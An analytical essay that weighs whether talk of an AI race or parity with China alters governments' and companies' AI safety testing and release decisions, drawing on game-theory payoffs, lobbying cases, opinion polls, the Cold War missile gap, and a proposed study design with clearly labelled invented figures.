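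An obvious objection is that talking about a rivalry doesn't cause it. Mollenkamp's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* reports that Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, calls the race framing incomplete but says that "the competition itself is real". OpenAI could assess the competition from Gemini 3 by running tests and counting its own users, without hearing about it from politicians.

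A small game shows when the reply works. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind. The last column shows an invented variation in which racing is more dangerous.

| What a country does | What its rival does | Payoff, as advocates see it | Payoff if racing is more dangerous (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
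| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |

Talk about the rival can change a country's decision with the invented payoffs, but not with the advocates' payoffs, which make racing the better choice whatever the rival does. If p is the chance that the rival races, the invented payoffs make racing worth 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p, and holding back worth 3(1 − p), so racing is better only if p is above one half. A country that puts the chance at 40% will hold back, and a speech that raises its estimate to 60% will make it race. A rival that sees this has good reason to race too.

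Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think a race to AGI was under way in 2025, although the rhetoric had moved in that direction. They also argued that a country can influence whether its opponent races.

To change what listeners do, talk of parity or losing also has to tell them something new. The head of an AI company knows how good a rival's public model is and probably won't learn much from a senator's speech, while the senator may depend entirely on what other people say. I therefore expect talk of parity to affect governments more than AI companies.

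### Who uses the talk, and for what

Talk of an AI race with China is common in Washington. In January 2026, Representative Blake Moore worried at a hearing that the phrase about winning the race had become so common that it was losing its effect. Mollenkamp found members of Congress using it for very different purposes. Andy Barr wanted more coal power for data centres, Brett Guthrie wanted faster permits, and Gregory Meeks wanted to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

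Most academic studies of this language interpret it but don't count how often it is used. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 and identifies a belief it calls "AI nationalism". Industry witnesses frequently invoked hostile competition between countries, and several senators then took up the link between unrestricted AI development and American values. That order suggests the senators learned the argument from the industry, but they could have believed it already. Ted Cruz warned in 2016 about ceding AI leadership to China.

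The German research group PEASEC (2025) summarizes a study by Schmid, Lambach and colleagues, which finds that AI competition between countries falls somewhere between an arms race and cooperation. Countries act from a mix of economic, security and status motives, and they rarely use their chances to work together.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) measures faith in technology's power to solve social problems in 14 texts that AI executives and other influential figures published between 2017 and 2025. It labels individual sentences, then subtracts those that question this power from those that express faith in it. Scores generally rose after ChatGPT came out, and they varied more between texts. The paper doesn't score talk of an AI race, and Pérez-Urbina declines to speculate about effects on society, but the same method could track talk of parity month by month.

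### Rhetoric as a lobbying tool

Transformer gives examples of companies and investors citing the race with China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would make America fall behind. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one on copyright.

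*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this narrative limits what regulators attempt at home and reduces international efforts to unenforceable statements of principle. It is easy to document that people use the narrative, but harder to show that it changes decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how they were used. He signed SB 53 a year later, when talk about China was at least as prominent.

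Warnings about a rival can also fail to persuade. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official concluded it was just a sales pitch.

The Pentagon was more receptive. Its AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, after years of warnings from contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI. AI also became much more useful in those years, so the Pentagon might have wanted more of it anyway.

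Transformer has its own interests here. It discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, which also paid for some of the research groups that shaped President Biden's China policy. Its examples are mostly public documents, though, so readers can check them.

A campaign may defeat a bill without changing what laboratories do. If a company already runs the tests the bill would have required, the bill's defeat has no immediate effect. Otherwise, the public loses tests it would have had. Neither case counts as cutting corners on safety, because the company hasn't dropped anything it had planned or promised. But the company is freer to cut its testing later, which a researcher would have to track separately.

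### Whether the talk persuades the public

An early survey experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, gave randomly chosen Americans one of three short news articles, while a control group got none. The first article said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking. Both groups then said whether they agreed with spending more on military AI and with cooperating with China.

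The article about staying ahead did little. Only the one quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military spending by 27%. The Hawking article carried a similar warning and did little, which makes the Musk result look fragile. Three articles and two questions gave six chances of finding something. If no article worked and the six comparisons were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% threshold with probability

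1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, was also told that an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore tested whether an argument about the race has any further effect on people who have already heard of the race. It couldn't test the effect of calling AI a race in the first place, and it included no questions about safety rules.

In a poll by America's New Majority Project, 66% of Americans at first preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After the pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the world leader, 50% still wanted limits and 33% wanted development as fast as possible, so the margin in favor of limits fell from 47 points to 17.

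This is the largest effect of race language in any of these surveys, but the design exaggerates it. People who hear an argument and then answer the same question again can guess that the pollster expects some of them to change their minds. A better experiment would ask each person only once, after giving a random half of them the China argument.

Wording matters a lot in AI polls even when they don't mention China. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The proposals also differed, so the 19-point range isn't due to wording alone, but it is slightly larger than the 16-point drop in support for limits in the China poll.

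In other polls, respondents chose directly between speed and caution. Vigers and Lall report a Gallup survey in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, and TIME reported an earlier poll by the AI Policy Institute.

| Poll | The cautious choice | The fast choice |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Develop as fast as possible even with fewer rules: 9% |
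| America's New Majority Project, before raising China | Limit rapid development: 66% | Allow it: 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, after raising China | Limit development: 50% | As fast as possible: 33% |
| TIME | Use America's lead to enforce safety limits: 50% | Race to outpace China: 23% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards: 78% | No regulation: 8% |

Some of these sponsors campaign on AI. The AI Policy Institute publishes research to inform policymakers, and its questions mention bioweapons and loss of human control, which probably raises support for standards. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' organizations. Gallup's result is more reassuring because its partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, helped make the case in Washington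 for competing with China, and the survey still found 80% support for keeping the rules.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if these might cede America's lead. A year earlier, a majority had also supported keeping that lead and slowing China down, so voters want both safety and the lead but choose safety when asked to pick one.

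Americans do care about leading in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37% of 2,000 Americans rated its importance 10 out of 10. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership mattered more, but were no more worried about China leading. Worry about China leading seems to come from people's views of China, so news that a Chinese model has caught up may not change it much.

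The Chinese public doesn't seem to want a race without rules either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries hypothetical policies with varying features. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international regulation to national regulation. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

If talk of parity changes policy, it probably does so more through officials than through voters. Politicians can ignore these majorities fairly safely while other issues matter more at elections. Dan Cassino, who runs a university poll, told Mollenkamp that he hadn't seen candidates campaigning hard on AI safety, and that voters were more concerned about energy prices.

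### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the United States hurried to build missiles while wrongly believing that the Soviet Union was ahead. This "missile gap" is a useful test of whether believing one is behind changes what is done, because an actual Soviet lead can't explain the build-up. But the order of events makes it less clear that the belief caused it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1955 | President Eisenhower gives long-range missiles the highest national priority |
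| October–November 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, and an expert panel urges Eisenhower to speed up missile-building |
| December 1957 | American intelligence estimates that the Soviets could have 500 missiles two or three years after deploying their first |
| 1960 | John F. Kennedy campaigns for president on the missile gap |
| February 1961 | Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tells reporters that there is no gap |
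| March 1961 | Kennedy asks Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast |
| September 1961 | American intelligence lowers its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 |
| 1967 | The American force levels off at 1,054 land-based long-range missiles |

The United States made missiles a priority two years before Sputnik and built most of them after learning that the missile gap didn't exist, so a false belief about being behind can't explain the whole buildup. The belief may have sped up the early programme. It may also have made the later one hard to reduce, because Kennedy had promised voters a stronger force and factories were ready to supply it.

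The best documentary evidence about cause is a speech McNamara gave in San Francisco in September 1967. He said that in 1961 the United States hadn't known how many missiles the Soviets would build, and that with better information it would have built fewer. He therefore blamed uncertainty about the future more than the mistaken count. But he was defending his own decisions, and uncertainty was a more respectable reason than campaign promises or pressure from the Air Force.

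The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, gave higher estimates of Soviet missiles than the other services did. Rendall and colleagues think today's technology lobbying resembles past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

A government can spend more on racing and on safety at the same time. In June 1962, in the middle of the missile build-up, Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. So proof that talk of losing increased spending on racing wouldn't show that it reduced spending on safety.

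The comparison with AI fails in several ways. One government decided how many missiles America bought, whereas several companies with paying customers decide when to release AI models. Soviet missiles were hard to count until satellites photographed them, but anyone can test a public AI model within hours, although unreleased models are more like the hidden missiles. Claims that an AI rival has caught up are also sometimes true, as with DeepSeek's R1, so a company that reacts to them may be reacting to the facts.

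### Why the effect on safety work is hard to measure

None of these text analyses, experiments and polls measures safety spending or release dates, so they can't show that talk of parity changes either one. Anyone who tried to show this would face three obstacles.

Companies mostly don't publish what they spend on safety. Talk of losing also tends to coincide with a real change in position, so their effects are hard to separate. When OpenAI promised earlier releases in January 2025, R1's scores, its downloads, the fall in Nvidia's shares and the warnings from politicians had all come within about a week. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models in the autumn of 2026 while Trump was insisting that America had to win, which is some evidence against such talk speeding up releases, but nobody knows how long the delays would have been with less of it.

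There are also very few leading developers. Suppose a study compares six of them after a burst of rhetoric, three that were strongly exposed to it and three that weren't. Even if the three exposed companies made the three largest cuts in testing, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. That only just meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

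### A study that could work

A researcher could still learn something by combining many bursts of rhetoric:

1. Count each week what share of news stories, hearings and official statements about AI say that a rival has caught up or is winning. Treat a week as a burst if the share is at least twice its average over the previous six months. Leave out statements by the developers, because a company may talk about losing just before it asks for looser rules.
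2. Before looking at any results, sort the developers by exposure. A company that the talk names as losing, or that depends on government contracts, is more exposed than one that the talk ignores.
3. Compare each company's safety work on its last model before the burst with its work on the first model after it.
4. Subtract the part of the difference that a change in the capability gap would explain.

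Every number in this example is invented:

| | More exposed developers | Less exposed developers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of safety testing before the burst | 30 | 28 | |
| Days of safety testing after it | 22 | 25 | |
| Change in testing | −8 | −3 | −5 |
| Change in lead over the nearest rival, in index points | −4 | −1 | −3 |

The exposed developers cut their testing by five days more than the others, but they also lost three more points of their lead. Suppose that in quiet months, each lost point goes with one day less of testing. The lost lead then accounts for three of the five days, and the estimated effect of the talk is

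−5 − (1 × −3) = −2 days

A two-day cut in testing time would be almost impossible to detect. If testing time varies from model to model with a standard deviation of six days, the researcher would need about 280 before-and-after pairs in each group for an 80% chance of finding the effect. With three companies per group, that would take more than 90 bursts. A ten-day cut would need only about 12 pairs per group, or four bursts. The study would need more pairs than this in practice, because the correction for the capability gap adds error and the same companies appear repeatedly. It could therefore detect a large cut in testing but could not rule out a small one.

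The most useful bursts of talk to study would be those in which the talk changed while the models stayed the same. The October 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index offers such a case, because it moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from just above GPT-6 Astra to well below it. If exposed companies hurried after claims of Chinese parity based on the old scores and relaxed after the new scores came out, the talk would be a much more likely cause than the capability gap.

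The same method would work for release dates if the researcher knew the date each company had planned before the burst. Outside evaluators who already work inside the laboratories could record planned dates and tests in confidence and publish only the averages.
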